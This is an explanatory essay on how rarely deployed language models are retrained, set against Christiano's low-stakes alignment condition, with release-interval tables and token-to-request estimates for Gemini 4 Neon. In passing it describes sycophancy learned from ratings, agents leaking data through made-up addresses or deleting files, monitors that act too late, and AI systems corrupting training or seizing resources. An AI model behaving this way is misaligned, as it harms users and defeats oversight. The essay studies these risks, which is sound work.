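# How often deployed AI models are corrected, compared with the assumption of continual online training

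## The low-stakes assumption and what it says about retraining

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Some arguments in the field assume that developers keep training a system while it is in use, on the decisions it actually makes, so that training removes a bad habit before it does much damage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, stated this assumption precisely in a 2021 post titled "Low-stakes alignment".

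With few exceptions, the companies behind today's large language models (the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) instead train a model, test it, release it and serve it unchanged for weeks or months until a successor is ready. During that time the model answers billions of requests. Increasingly, it also issues tool calls, which are instructions to run code, send a message or use another program. The harm a flaw can do depends largely on how many of these outputs the model produces between corrections, and Christiano's definition includes a quantity that counts them.

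### How a model is trained, released and replaced

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, which together determine how the model responds to any text. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

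Developers shape a model's behaviour in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely. The scores come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification. They also save the model's weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. To release a model, they pick one checkpoint and copy it onto the servers that answer users.

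From that moment the weights stay frozen. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy example of how the model then generates text. Given the words "The dog chased" and only three possible continuations, the model assigns "cat" a probability of 66%, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word. Because the weights are frozen, every user who types those words gets the same odds. If one of the continuations is harmful, it will keep appearing at the same rate until somebody intervenes.

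A frozen model can appear to learn from examples in its prompt. If the prompt pairs 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and 5 with 25, the model will answer 49 for 7. Krishnamurthy stresses that no weights change when this happens. The examples are part of the text the model is continuing, and they don't affect the next user's conversation. The same is true when software looks up documents and places them before the question.

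Developers can quickly change what users see without any training. They can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text), add a filter that blocks certain requests or replies, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint. A lasting change to the weights requires more training and another release. Krishnamurthy puts the cycle for such updates at "weeks to months" and notes that providers do not update after each conversation, though intervals vary widely between companies.

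### What online training would change

Online training means updating a model's weights during deployment, using data from that deployment. The developer serves users with one checkpoint and records a sample of the requests and outputs. People or automatic checks score the sample. The developer then trains on the scored outputs to produce a new checkpoint, which replaces the old one and supplies the next sample. Ordinary post-training already uses almost all of these steps. Online training differs in where the data come from and how soon they affect what users get.

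One technical obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) describe in *Introducing Nested Learning* as the loss of proficiency on old tasks when a model learns new ones. Krishnamurthy attributes this to a network spreading what it knows across all its weights, so an adjustment that fits new data also disturbs weights that older skills depend on. A common remedy is to hold most of the weights fixed and train a small added set, with a penalty for changes that would distort what the model already learned.

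Researchers use the broader term continual learning for a system's ability to keep learning after release, in its weights or in stored memory, and they do not consider it solved. In June 2026, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni wrote in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models lack this ability. They propose an offline "sleep" phase in which a model moves what it learned during use into its long-term weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the knowledge inside Google's models would stop being frozen only if Google ships this design.

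*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to online training in the strict sense. It describes a service that sits behind an ordinary chat interface and updates an agent's weights from the stream of tasks the agent encounters. Because real situations can't be reset, the service stores each attempt and trains on it repeatedly. On the adversarial task they tried, updating the weights led to better performance on later tasks and less forgetting than placing past experience in the prompt. This is encouraging, but it is a result from a single task, far from the scale of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

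### Christiano's condition

At the end of 2021, Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, for a podcast. Christiano was then looking for a good objective, meaning a measure of success such that a system trained to do well on it does what people want. Alignment researchers often call this search "outer alignment". It is separate from the worry that a system trained on a good objective may still misbehave on inputs unlike any in its training. Christiano found the term "outer alignment" vague and wanted a special case that he could state exactly.

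He informally calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain. This is a strong requirement, because all the AI systems in the world together must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people. If they try, further training has to change their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

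Whether a situation is low-stakes therefore depends partly on how quickly the AI is retrained. Suppose a shop lets an AI decide on refunds of up to $20. If the shop retrains it every night, a customer who finds a way to trick it costs the shop a day's worth of bad refunds, so the situation is low-stakes. If the shop retrains it once a year, the same trick could ruin the business, so the situation is not low-stakes even though each refund is just as small.

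The formal version uses the following quantities:

- x[1], x[2], … x[T] are the inputs the AI receives, one after another, and y[1], y[2], … y[T] are its outputs. T is the total number of decisions.
- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.
- ρ is a bound on how far U[t](y) and U[t](y′) can differ for any two outputs y and y′. It is the most that a single decision can change the total outcome.
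- k is the latency. The developer can train on all data up to step t before the model has to make the decision at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved.

U isolates the effect of one decision by assuming that everything afterwards goes well, so damage lowers U only to the extent that later good behaviour cannot repair it. A mistaken refund that the AI could reverse the next morning barely lowers U, but giving a stranger the password to the shop's accounts lowers it a lot, because the AI cannot recover the stolen money by behaving well afterwards. Christiano also assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random, so that the expected result of an output it would not normally choose is well defined.

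The notation O(…) means "up to some constant multiple". Because of the factor √T, the permitted shortfall grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions. When T rises a hundredfold, from ten thousand to a million, √T rises only tenfold, so the permitted average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Over enough decisions that average becomes arbitrarily small, provided that training continues throughout.

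Christiano describes the product ρk as the total damage that AI systems can do before retraining, and says his bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If the AI could destroy most of what people value within one retraining delay, a guarantee about the long-run average would be useless, because there might be no long run.

### Why the delay counts decisions

The delay k has to be a number of decisions, because ρ limits the harm from one decision and the product of the two has to be an amount of harm. Alek Westover's later note on his website, which restates Christiano's setting, treats the delay as a stretch of time and allows a training delay of one to three months.

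If a large retailer uses the refund system to make a million decisions a day, and 30 days pass between collecting data and releasing a model trained on them, k is 30 million. For a corner shop with the same software and delay but only a hundred decisions a day, k is 3,000. With at most $20 at risk in each decision, ρk is $600 million for the retailer and $60,000 for the shop. Westover's figure of one to three months would put the retailer's k between 30 and 90 million. Because k rises with traffic even when the release schedule stays the same, we can infer very little about it from the schedule alone.

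These products are upper bounds, because they assume that the AI takes the worst available option every time, which a merely flawed model would not do. If a quirk made it wrongly pay a refund in one case in a thousand, the retailer would lose $600,000 on 30,000 refunds over the 30 days. The upper bound is still the relevant figure for a system that might misbehave systematically, because one set of frozen weights makes all 30 million decisions, and its mistakes are therefore correlated, unlike those of a thousand different clerks.

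The delay k can be in days, as long as ρ covers a whole day of decisions. For the retailer, k is then 30 and ρ is $20 million, and their product is still $600 million. Multiplying a delay in days by the harm from a single decision would be a mistake. Unlike ρk, the √T factor changes with the choice of unit, which is a reason to read the formula as a description of how losses grow, not a way to compute them.

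### How retraining deals with changed inputs

A model usually does worst on inputs that differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference "distribution shift". It is a constant difficulty for a model with frozen weights, because the developer must guess in advance what users will ask. Christiano's main claim is that the developer does not need to make this guess when the stakes are low and retraining continues.

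Suppose fraudsters discover in March that the refund system always pays for a broken zip, and its training hasn't prepared it for a wave of false claims about zips. With frozen weights, the trick works until the next release unless the shop blocks it another way. With online training, the false claims enter the training data as they arrive, the people checking refunds mark the payments as wrong, and the next checkpoint approves fewer such claims. Because each refund is small and the delay is short, the shop loses little money, and nobody had to anticipate the fraud.

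This rests on a standard type of result in online learning theory, where "regret" means the gap between what a learner achieved and what it would have achieved by acting well from the start. Because U supposes good behaviour after each step, the total regret is a sum of separate losses, one for each decision, and training can work on them one at a time. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps, keeps such a sum within a multiple of √T if the error it reduces is convex. Convex means roughly that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom.

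Neural networks do not satisfy that requirement, and Christiano says he cannot prove the bound for them, though he expects something like it to hold. He argues that when gradient descent fails to find the best weights, the failure should hold back aligned and unaligned models alike. In any case, a workable alignment method would have to come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an equally capable misaligned one. He says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted his view. He works through the argument only for k = 1, where every decision benefits from all the earlier ones, and says that longer delays are basically the same. That seems safe enough when k is 2 or 3, but it deserves more scrutiny when k is 30 million, because the model then makes millions of decisions before it can learn from any of them.

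The guarantee also ends when training stops. A model that did well on average during months of online training may do arbitrarily badly on new kinds of input once its weights are frozen, and the argument does not bound the loss until the model is retrained on corrective data.

If the argument is right, the remaining problem is the training objective. Retraining moves a system towards whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the scores reflect what people want. Suppose the shop scores its refund system by asking customers whether they were satisfied. Fraudsters who got refunds would say they were, so every round of training would teach the system to pay out more readily, and more frequent retraining would only make this happen sooner. Krishnamurthy describes a real example, sycophancy, which is the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. Human raters tend to prefer polite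 and validating answers, even on factual questions, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

Christiano acknowledges that even honest and careful scorers cannot compute U exactly, because the consequences of some decisions take years to appear. He therefore asks only that the model do as well as an aligned model in expectation, by the best judgement available at the time, rather than on every possible course of events. The model no longer has to cope with unfamiliar situations unaided, but the approach still depends heavily on the scorers' ability to recognise good and bad behaviour in them.

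### A subproblem, and a later use of it

Christiano offers the low-stakes condition as a piece of the alignment problem to work on, and does not claim that real deployments satisfy it. He splits the problem roughly into "low stakes and handling catastrophes", and starts with low stakes because he knows how to define it. He reasons that it is certainly no harder than the full problem, so solving it would be progress, and a researcher who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the full problem too. He also expects a good objective to require something like knowing what the model knows, since a scorer with less information than the model is easy to mislead. Progress on that might also help with catastrophes.

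In the comments on the post, he added that the low-stakes condition describes the problem people face, and that it doesn't justify ignoring dangers the training method itself creates. If a developer's way of retraining created a new way for sudden, large damage to happen, the setting would no longer be low-stakes.

A situation can be low-stakes in his sense and still end in disaster. He imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No AI could take over such a world in one stroke, but things could still get steadily worse through many small steps if people could not understand what the AI was doing. The objective would again be at fault, because the people who supply the scores would see nothing wrong with each step. Retraining on those scores would not help, however often it happened.

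Later work has treated the condition as something a company might bring about. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer could argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The system is an agent that an AI company runs internally to help with its AI research, and it handles only conceptual and empirical questions, not value judgements. It is trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The argument starts from a low-stakes setting, because there the developer can rely on online training to keep the harm from changed inputs small. With a perfect objective, the sketch arrives at Christiano's bound of O(ρk√T).

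The paper calls the setting low-stakes partly because continuous online training leaves the agent only the bad actions that the debate fails to catch. In the argument, online training therefore both deals with changed inputs and helps make the stakes low. A company that ran the same agent on frozen weights would lose both benefits, and would need some other reason to think that the agent could do little harm between releases.

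## How often the main developers replace their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a dated note whenever they add a model to their API (application programming interface), the service other companies' software uses to call their models. The dates show how long each set of weights stays current, which is a rough measure of how often users receive the results of further training.

### Releases from mid-2025 to December 2026

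Each company sells several models at once, and a new cheap model does not help people who use an expensive one. The relevant interval is therefore the time between a model and its successor in the same line.

OpenAI's main line is the series of its most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives launch dates for seven of them, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date of the eighth. This count omits cheaper models, slower "Pro" versions and specialist models for fields such as coding. Anthropic's four lines are, from cheapest to most expensive, Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, which began in June 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) cover most of the launches, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add Fable 5.2.

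For Google, the count includes only the top Gemini models. The dates of the first three, two of which Google labelled previews, come from Google (2026). 9to5Google reported the announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. The date of its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed that republishes Google's notices. The count excludes Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) because Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* places it just behind "larger, slower models".

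| Line | Releases counted | Days between them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top model | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (24 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 98, 28, 84, 50, 76, 56, 75 | 67 |
| Claude Opus | 4 (22 May 2025), 4.1 (5 Aug), 4.5 (24 Nov), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 70 |
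| Claude Fable | 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 84, 69 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 (29 Sep 2025), 4.6 (17 Feb 2026), 5 (30 Jun), 5.5 (28 Sep) | 141, 133, 90 | 121 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (15 Oct 2025), 5.5 (7 Oct 2026) | 357 | 357 |
| Google, top Gemini | 2.5 Pro (17 Jun 2025), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), 4 Argon (30 Sep), 4 Carbon (10 Nov) | 154, 93, 223, 41 | 128 |

OpenAI's release cycle has not shortened. The first three intervals between releases average 70 days and the last three average 69. Counting the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) would lower the overall average from 67 days to 58.

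The average gap between Anthropic's Opus releases fell from 86 days over the first three intervals to 53 over the last three. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* includes the remark that OpenAI's cadence had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, and the Opus dates give that some support. But Anthropic seems fast partly because it runs more model lines at once. From the end of September 2025 to mid-April 2026 it launched a model of some kind every 40 days on average, and from then until 9 November every 23 days. A business that had built its product on Haiku 4.5 still waited almost a year for a successor.

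The intervals at which Google replaces its models show no trend. In late June 2026, a copy of its developer documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026) still listed the February preview as the newest Pro model, although the cheaper Flash line had moved on to version 3.5. Google launched three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. It plans to send all requests for Argon to Carbon from 15 December, 76 days after it announced Argon.

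ChatGPT's everyday chat model changes more often than OpenAI's top model line. OpenAI gives API customers an alias that always points to the current version of the chat model. Between 11 December 2025 and 7 October 2026, it moved these chat aliases to a new version eight times, or about every 37 days. The shortest gap was 13 days, between the introduction of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and an update on 16 March. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), that update was made to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as ending a reply with "You'll never believe…". The last four gaps lengthened from 23 days to 27, 43 and 62. Even the shortest gap is much longer than at Cursor, a coding company that retrains some of its models within hours.

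### What fills the weeks

Developers begin a new version by gathering data. They write tasks, pay people to compare answers or write better ones, build automatic checks for code and mathematics, and collect cases where the current model failed. They then have to remove duplicates and private details, and make sure that the people scoring answers agree on what a good answer is.

Post-training comes next, and much of the work is balancing competing goals. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones, and training it to be brief can make it leave out steps. Developers compare checkpoints as they go, change the mix of data, and repeat parts of the run.

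Most evaluation can start only once a checkpoint is nearly finished. Developers measure its ability on fixed sets of problems, try to provoke harmful answers, and may give outside testers access. If the checkpoint fails, they train it further and repeat any test whose result could have changed. Companies can shorten this stage by running tests in parallel, but people still need time to read the results. A model can also pass these tests and still have problems, as with a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days.

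Developers release models in stages because small tests usually miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million requests from real users will contain about ten examples. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-6 Astra to customers in Daybreak, its programme for approved cybersecurity work, before releasing it more widely, Constellation Research reported.

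Google's notes on Gemini 2.5 Pro are an unusually clear record of the stages of a model's release. Google released an experimental version on 25 March 2025, new previews on 6 May and 5 June, and the stable version on 17 June, 84 days after the first release. It automatically moved customers from the March preview to the May one.

The cycles overlap, so the interval between releases understates how long a correction can take. A model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its general training text ends, gives some idea of how much. APIYI (2026), a reseller of API access, lists 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, 126 days before its launch. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a directory entry, gives 18 May for its successor, 183 days before launch. Neither is a first-hand source. If both are right, two models launched 75 days apart have cutoffs 18 days apart, which would fit a company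 doing another round of post-training on a model trained on similar text. Post-training data can be much more recent than the cutoff, so these figures don't measure how quickly developers respond to a fault.

Some waiting is unavoidable, though. If OpenAI launches a top model every 67 days and closes the training data 30 days before each launch, a fault found just before the closing date can be corrected in the next release, 30 days later, but one found just after it has to wait about 97 days for the following release. Christiano's latency k would then be the number of decisions made in 30 to 97 days. The 30 days is an assumption, since the companies' release notes don't give the closing date.

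### What companies change without new weights

Because retraining is slow, companies make many of their quickest corrections to the software around the model. The system prompt is the easiest part to edit. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the prompt that sets its default personality. Such a change applies to the next conversation a user starts, but only in products that use that prompt. Businesses that call the model through the API generally write their own system prompts.

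Companies also put filters and monitors around a model. Anthropic sorts some refusals into categories such as "bio", and in September 2026 it resumed charging customers for refusals in the categories where it measures few false alarms. OpenAI introduced "misalignment monitoring" with GPT-6 Astra. The monitor checks an agent's work for problems and can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review. The agent keeps working during the check, so it may finish a harmful action before the monitor reacts.

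Developers can also limit a model's tools without changing the model. In October 2026 Anthropic changed the program that fetches web pages for its hosted agents so that it opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of an agent leaking private data by including it in a made-up address. The model is as likely as before to try this, but the attempt fails. In Christiano's terms, the change lowers ρ, the most harm that one decision can do, and leaves k unchanged.

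Routing sends a request to one model or another. In 2025 OpenAI's router passed sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its slower reasoning models. On 3 October OpenAI announced that it had updated GPT-5 Instant to handle such conversations as well as the reasoning models did, and that the router would now send many of them to GPT-5 Instant. Routing had been a stopgap while OpenAI improved that model. Routing can also change behaviour that nobody complained about. Since 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot, businesses that ask Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro have received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, even if they haven't changed their own code.

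The last group of changes concerns how a company runs the model. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that "model weights are unchanged". In September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, three days after launching them, and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. Anthropic's notes for 3 November list three older models among those whose text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written. On one of them, Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing if the customer changes the settings that control how the model chooses its next word, which suggests that Anthropic adds the pattern at that step and not by retraining.

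These changes are quick to make, but someone has to notice the fault first. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at its two lighter settings, because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by accident and did not restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. The fix required no retraining, yet the error lasted about twice as long as the gap between GPT-5.3 Instant and its update. The response can be much faster when automatic monitoring detects a fault. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it and went back to the earlier version, because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

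Companies can also stop serving a model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July.

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of change a company has made. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 29 October 2026 to reduce "overly flattering language". OpenAI didn't specify whether it had retrained the model or edited the prompt. The update went to people on the free and cheapest plans and to those who hadn't signed in, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the same main model as before.

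### How much of the traffic reaches training

Christiano's argument assumes that developers train on the decisions the deployed model makes. Releasing a model every two months would satisfy this, though slowly, if each version were trained on traffic from the previous one. But the companies' terms exclude much of that traffic from training. At the end of 2025, all three companies' terms distinguished between personal accounts and business customers.

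| Company | Personal accounts | Business and API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user turns this off | Does not train on it unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and coding sessions if the user's consent setting is on | Does not train on it unless the customer opts in |
| Google | May use chats to improve its models while the user's activity setting is on | Does not train on paid API traffic; may train on free API traffic in most countries |

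Before August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats, except those that users submitted as feedback or that its safety reviewers flagged. That month it announced that it would ask Free, Pro and Max users whether it could train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. The consent switch was on by default, and users had to choose by early October to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if users agree and for 30 days if they decline. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to anyone using Claude through the API, including through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

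Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2 and does not offer the model to customers who want nothing stored, unless it has expressly authorised an exception. A company can use such records to investigate abuse without having any right to train on them. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, so if Anthropic deletes the records on time, most records of what business customers did with one version are gone before the next one arrives.

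None of the three companies states in its release notes what share of its traffic it uses for training, but invented figures show how small the share could be. Suppose personal accounts produce half of a company's traffic, three quarters of their users leave the setting on, and the company samples one eligible chat in a hundred. It then trains on 0.375% of its traffic. A share that small wouldn't by itself rule out calling the process online training, because a learner doesn't need to see all of its decisions if it sees a fair sample. With a billion chats a month, the company would still have 3.75 million for training, and a fault that occurs in one chat in a thousand would appear in about 3,750 of them.

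The sample isn't representative, however, because the terms leave out whole kinds of use. Businesses that connect a model to their payments, customer records or code mostly do so through the API or a business account, and their traffic stays out of training by default. A fault that appears only in those settings won't appear in personal chats, however many are sampled. A model's price can matter too. Google offers Gemini 4 Hydrogen on both the free and paid tiers of its API but restricts Neon to paying customers, according to Releasebot. Under the terms in the table, Google may therefore learn from some of Hydrogen's API traffic but none of Neon's.

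Developers have partial substitutes for continual online training. They learn from their own employees' use of the model, simulated offices and websites, customers who opt in or complain, and alerts from monitors. If a monitor stops an agent that is deleting files it shouldn't touch, the developer can write a similar task and train on that without using the customer's records. This may work well for known faults, but it is weaker against unexpected ones, and Christiano's case for online training rested on not having to guess what will go wrong.

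The companies may be doing something like a slow, partial form of online training on personal chats, if they score the chats they collect and train on the scores. Their terms permit this but don't promise it. Traffic from businesses is mostly left out. If the shop with the refund system rents its model through an API and has not opted in, the false claims about broken zips stay out of the developer's training data, even if the developer releases a new model every week. The shop would have to deal with the fraud itself, by rewriting its prompt, adding a check on refunds, or paying to train its own version of the model.

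## Gemini 4 Neon and the work done by one model version

Companies seldom publish how much work a single model version does, but Google has released a figure for Gemini 4 Neon. It launched Neon on 18 November 2026 for long programming, office and scientific tasks, placing it between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Carbon in its range. On 4 December Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote on X that Neon had "crossed 100T cumulative tokens on our APIs", or 100 trillion short pieces of text. Mint's *Musk has a two-word reaction to Google’s Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) quotes the whole post. The figure is Google's own, and according to Infobae's *Google asegura que los suscriptores de su plan más caro de IA* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic publish no equivalent.

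Over 16 days, 100 trillion tokens averages 6.25 trillion a day, or about 4.3 billion a minute. Pichai wrote that the launch was "two weeks ago", so Neon may have reached the total slightly sooner, and 14 days would give 7.1 trillion a day. Customers were still moving to the model during this period, so daily volume had probably risen well above both averages by December. Pichai also wrote that Neon reached the total 50% faster than any earlier Google model. If he meant one and a half times the speed, the previous fastest model took about 24 days.

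Christiano's latency k is a number of decisions, so these token counts are useful only if they can be converted into requests. A decision here means the model's output for one API request, either a reply to a person or a tool call.

### Input, cached and output tokens

A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. In Polish, "pies" (dog) is one token and "wiewiórka" (squirrel) is five, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę. "Nigdy nie sądziłem, że powiem biliard* (2026). In English, 10,000 tokens is very roughly 7,500 words.

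Input tokens are everything the customer sends in a request, including the system prompt, any documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are what the model generates. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Neon's customers pay $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Output tokens cost more, largely because each one needs its own pass through the network, while the model can process input tokens together.

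Cached tokens are input that Google has recently processed. If every request from an airline's help desk begins with the same 20,000-token rulebook, Google can store the results of processing it and reuse them for the next passenger at a lower price. The rulebook still affects the reply as much as it would without caching.

Only the output can affect anything outside the model. Pichai did not say how many of the 100 trillion tokens were input and how many were output, or whether the total includes cached tokens. Most of the total is probably input, which is text that customers sent.

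### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps. It issues a tool call, receives the result and chooses what to do next. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent's software usually resends the whole history at every step.

A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug, giving it 20,000 tokens of instructions and code to start from. At each step the model generates 500 tokens, including one tool call, and the tool returns 1,500 more. The second request has 22,000 input tokens and the fiftieth has 118,000. After 50 steps the model has processed 3.45 million input tokens and generated 25,000 output tokens, an average of 69,500 tokens per request. The session contains only 120,000 tokens of distinct text. At Neon's full prices the input would cost $10.35 and the output 38 cents, which is why cached input matters so much to companies that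 run agents.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym might use 500 tokens, and the model makes one decision. Each of the agent's 50 decisions uses 139 times as many tokens. A company whose customers switch from chatbots to agents could therefore report a huge rise in tokens with little change in the number of decisions. The agent's decisions are more likely to matter, however, because a tool call can delete a file or send a message. Anthropic has used a sample of a million agent tool calls to estimate what share of these actions are irreversible.

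Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, raise the count further. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. The Decoder concludes that Google's token totals mainly reflect computing effort, and that seems right. A model can also issue several tool calls in reply to one request, which causes a smaller error in the other direction.

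### From tokens to requests

The best available check on tokens per request is more than a year old. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini API requests more than double in five months*, citing the technology news site The Information, reports about 35 billion Gemini API requests in March 2025 and 85 billion in August, apparently as monthly totals. That October, Pichai (2025) told investors that customers were sending 7 billion tokens a minute through the API, or about 312 trillion in a 31-day month. Dividing that by the August requests gives roughly 3,700 tokens per request. The result is crude because the two counts are about two months apart and may not cover exactly the same traffic.

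Neon probably averages more tokens per request than the 2025 average. Google sells it for long tasks, it accepts up to a million tokens at once, and customers were using agents much more by late 2026. 100 trillion tokens would be 27 billion requests at the 2025 average, 10 billion at 10,000 tokens per request, and 2 billion at 50,000.

The bug-fixing session gives some idea of which average is more realistic. If an ordinary request uses 2,000 tokens and all other requests come from agent sessions like that one, an average of 10,000 tokens means that agents make about 12% of requests and use over 80% of the tokens. An average of 50,000 means that agents make about 71% of requests, which is possible for a model that Google promotes for programming but seems high for everything its customers do with it. Ten billion is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the first 16 days, though it could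 easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

On the central estimate, a fault that appears once in 100,000 requests would have occurred about 100,000 times by 4 December. With 2 billion requests, it would have occurred 20,000 times.

Some customers make enough requests to encounter such a fault every day. EconoTimes reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, recorded 156.81 billion Neon tokens on 4 December, about 2.5% of the model's average daily total. At 10,000 tokens per request, that is nearly 16 million requests and about 160 cases of the fault in one day.

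### How long Neon might stay in use

Pichai (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash, part of Google's cheaper Flash line, in *I/O 2026* on 19 May. Google announced its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, 63 days later, on 21 July. By comparison, the top Gemini models have lasted 128 days on average before a newer one appeared.

A model can stay in service long after its successor is released. Google served the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro through its API for 532 days, so a year in service is not an extreme assumption for Neon. The table applies the average of 6.25 trillion tokens a day to each period.

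| Time in service | Tokens | Requests at 50,000 tokens each | Requests at 10,000 tokens each | Requests at 3,700 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days (to 4 December) | 100 trillion | 2 billion | 10 billion | 27 billion |
| 63 days | 394 trillion | 8 billion | 39 billion | 106 billion |
| 128 days | 800 trillion | 16 billion | 80 billion | 216 billion |
| 365 days | 2,281 trillion | 46 billion | 228 billion | 617 billion |

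The most defensible estimate seems to be that Neon handles 8 billion to 80 billion requests before a successor arrives. If a fault is present on Neon's first day and only the next model corrects it, this total is Christiano's k. It is far larger than the imaginary retailer's 30 million refund decisions.

The weakest assumption is that daily volume stays constant. Google's total API traffic grew 40% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and if Neon's grows similarly, the table's figures are too low. A successor would draw customers away, which makes the one-year row the most doubtful. Google may also be unable to serve everyone who wants the model. Pichai (2026) said in the July *Q2 2026 earnings call* that demand for Google's models still exceeded its capacity.

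The estimate also leaves out any work Neon does outside the API. Paying subscribers have been able to use it in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's programming platform, since its launch, and in Google Search's AI Mode since 4 December.

### Traffic across a whole company

Most published figures combine every model a company runs. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) collects the total API traffic Google has reported each quarter for the models it builds itself. None of the figures below is for a single version, except Neon's.

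| Date | Volume | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About 85 billion API requests, apparently for the month | All Gemini models in the API |
| October 2025 | 7 billion API tokens a minute | All Google's own models |
| February 2026 | Over 10 billion API tokens a minute | All Google's own models |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 billion API tokens a minute | All Google's own models |
| May 2026 | About 19 billion API tokens a minute | All Google's own models |
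| May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion) | All Google's products |
| July 2026 | About 22 billion API tokens a minute | All Google's own models |
| October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion API tokens a minute | All Google's own models |
| 18 November to 4 December 2026 | 100 trillion API tokens, or about 4.3 billion a minute | One version, Gemini 4 Neon |

At less than three weeks old, Neon was already handling about 14% of the company's API traffic, based on Neon's average rate and the company's total rate in October. The share may be a little lower if the total has grown since then.

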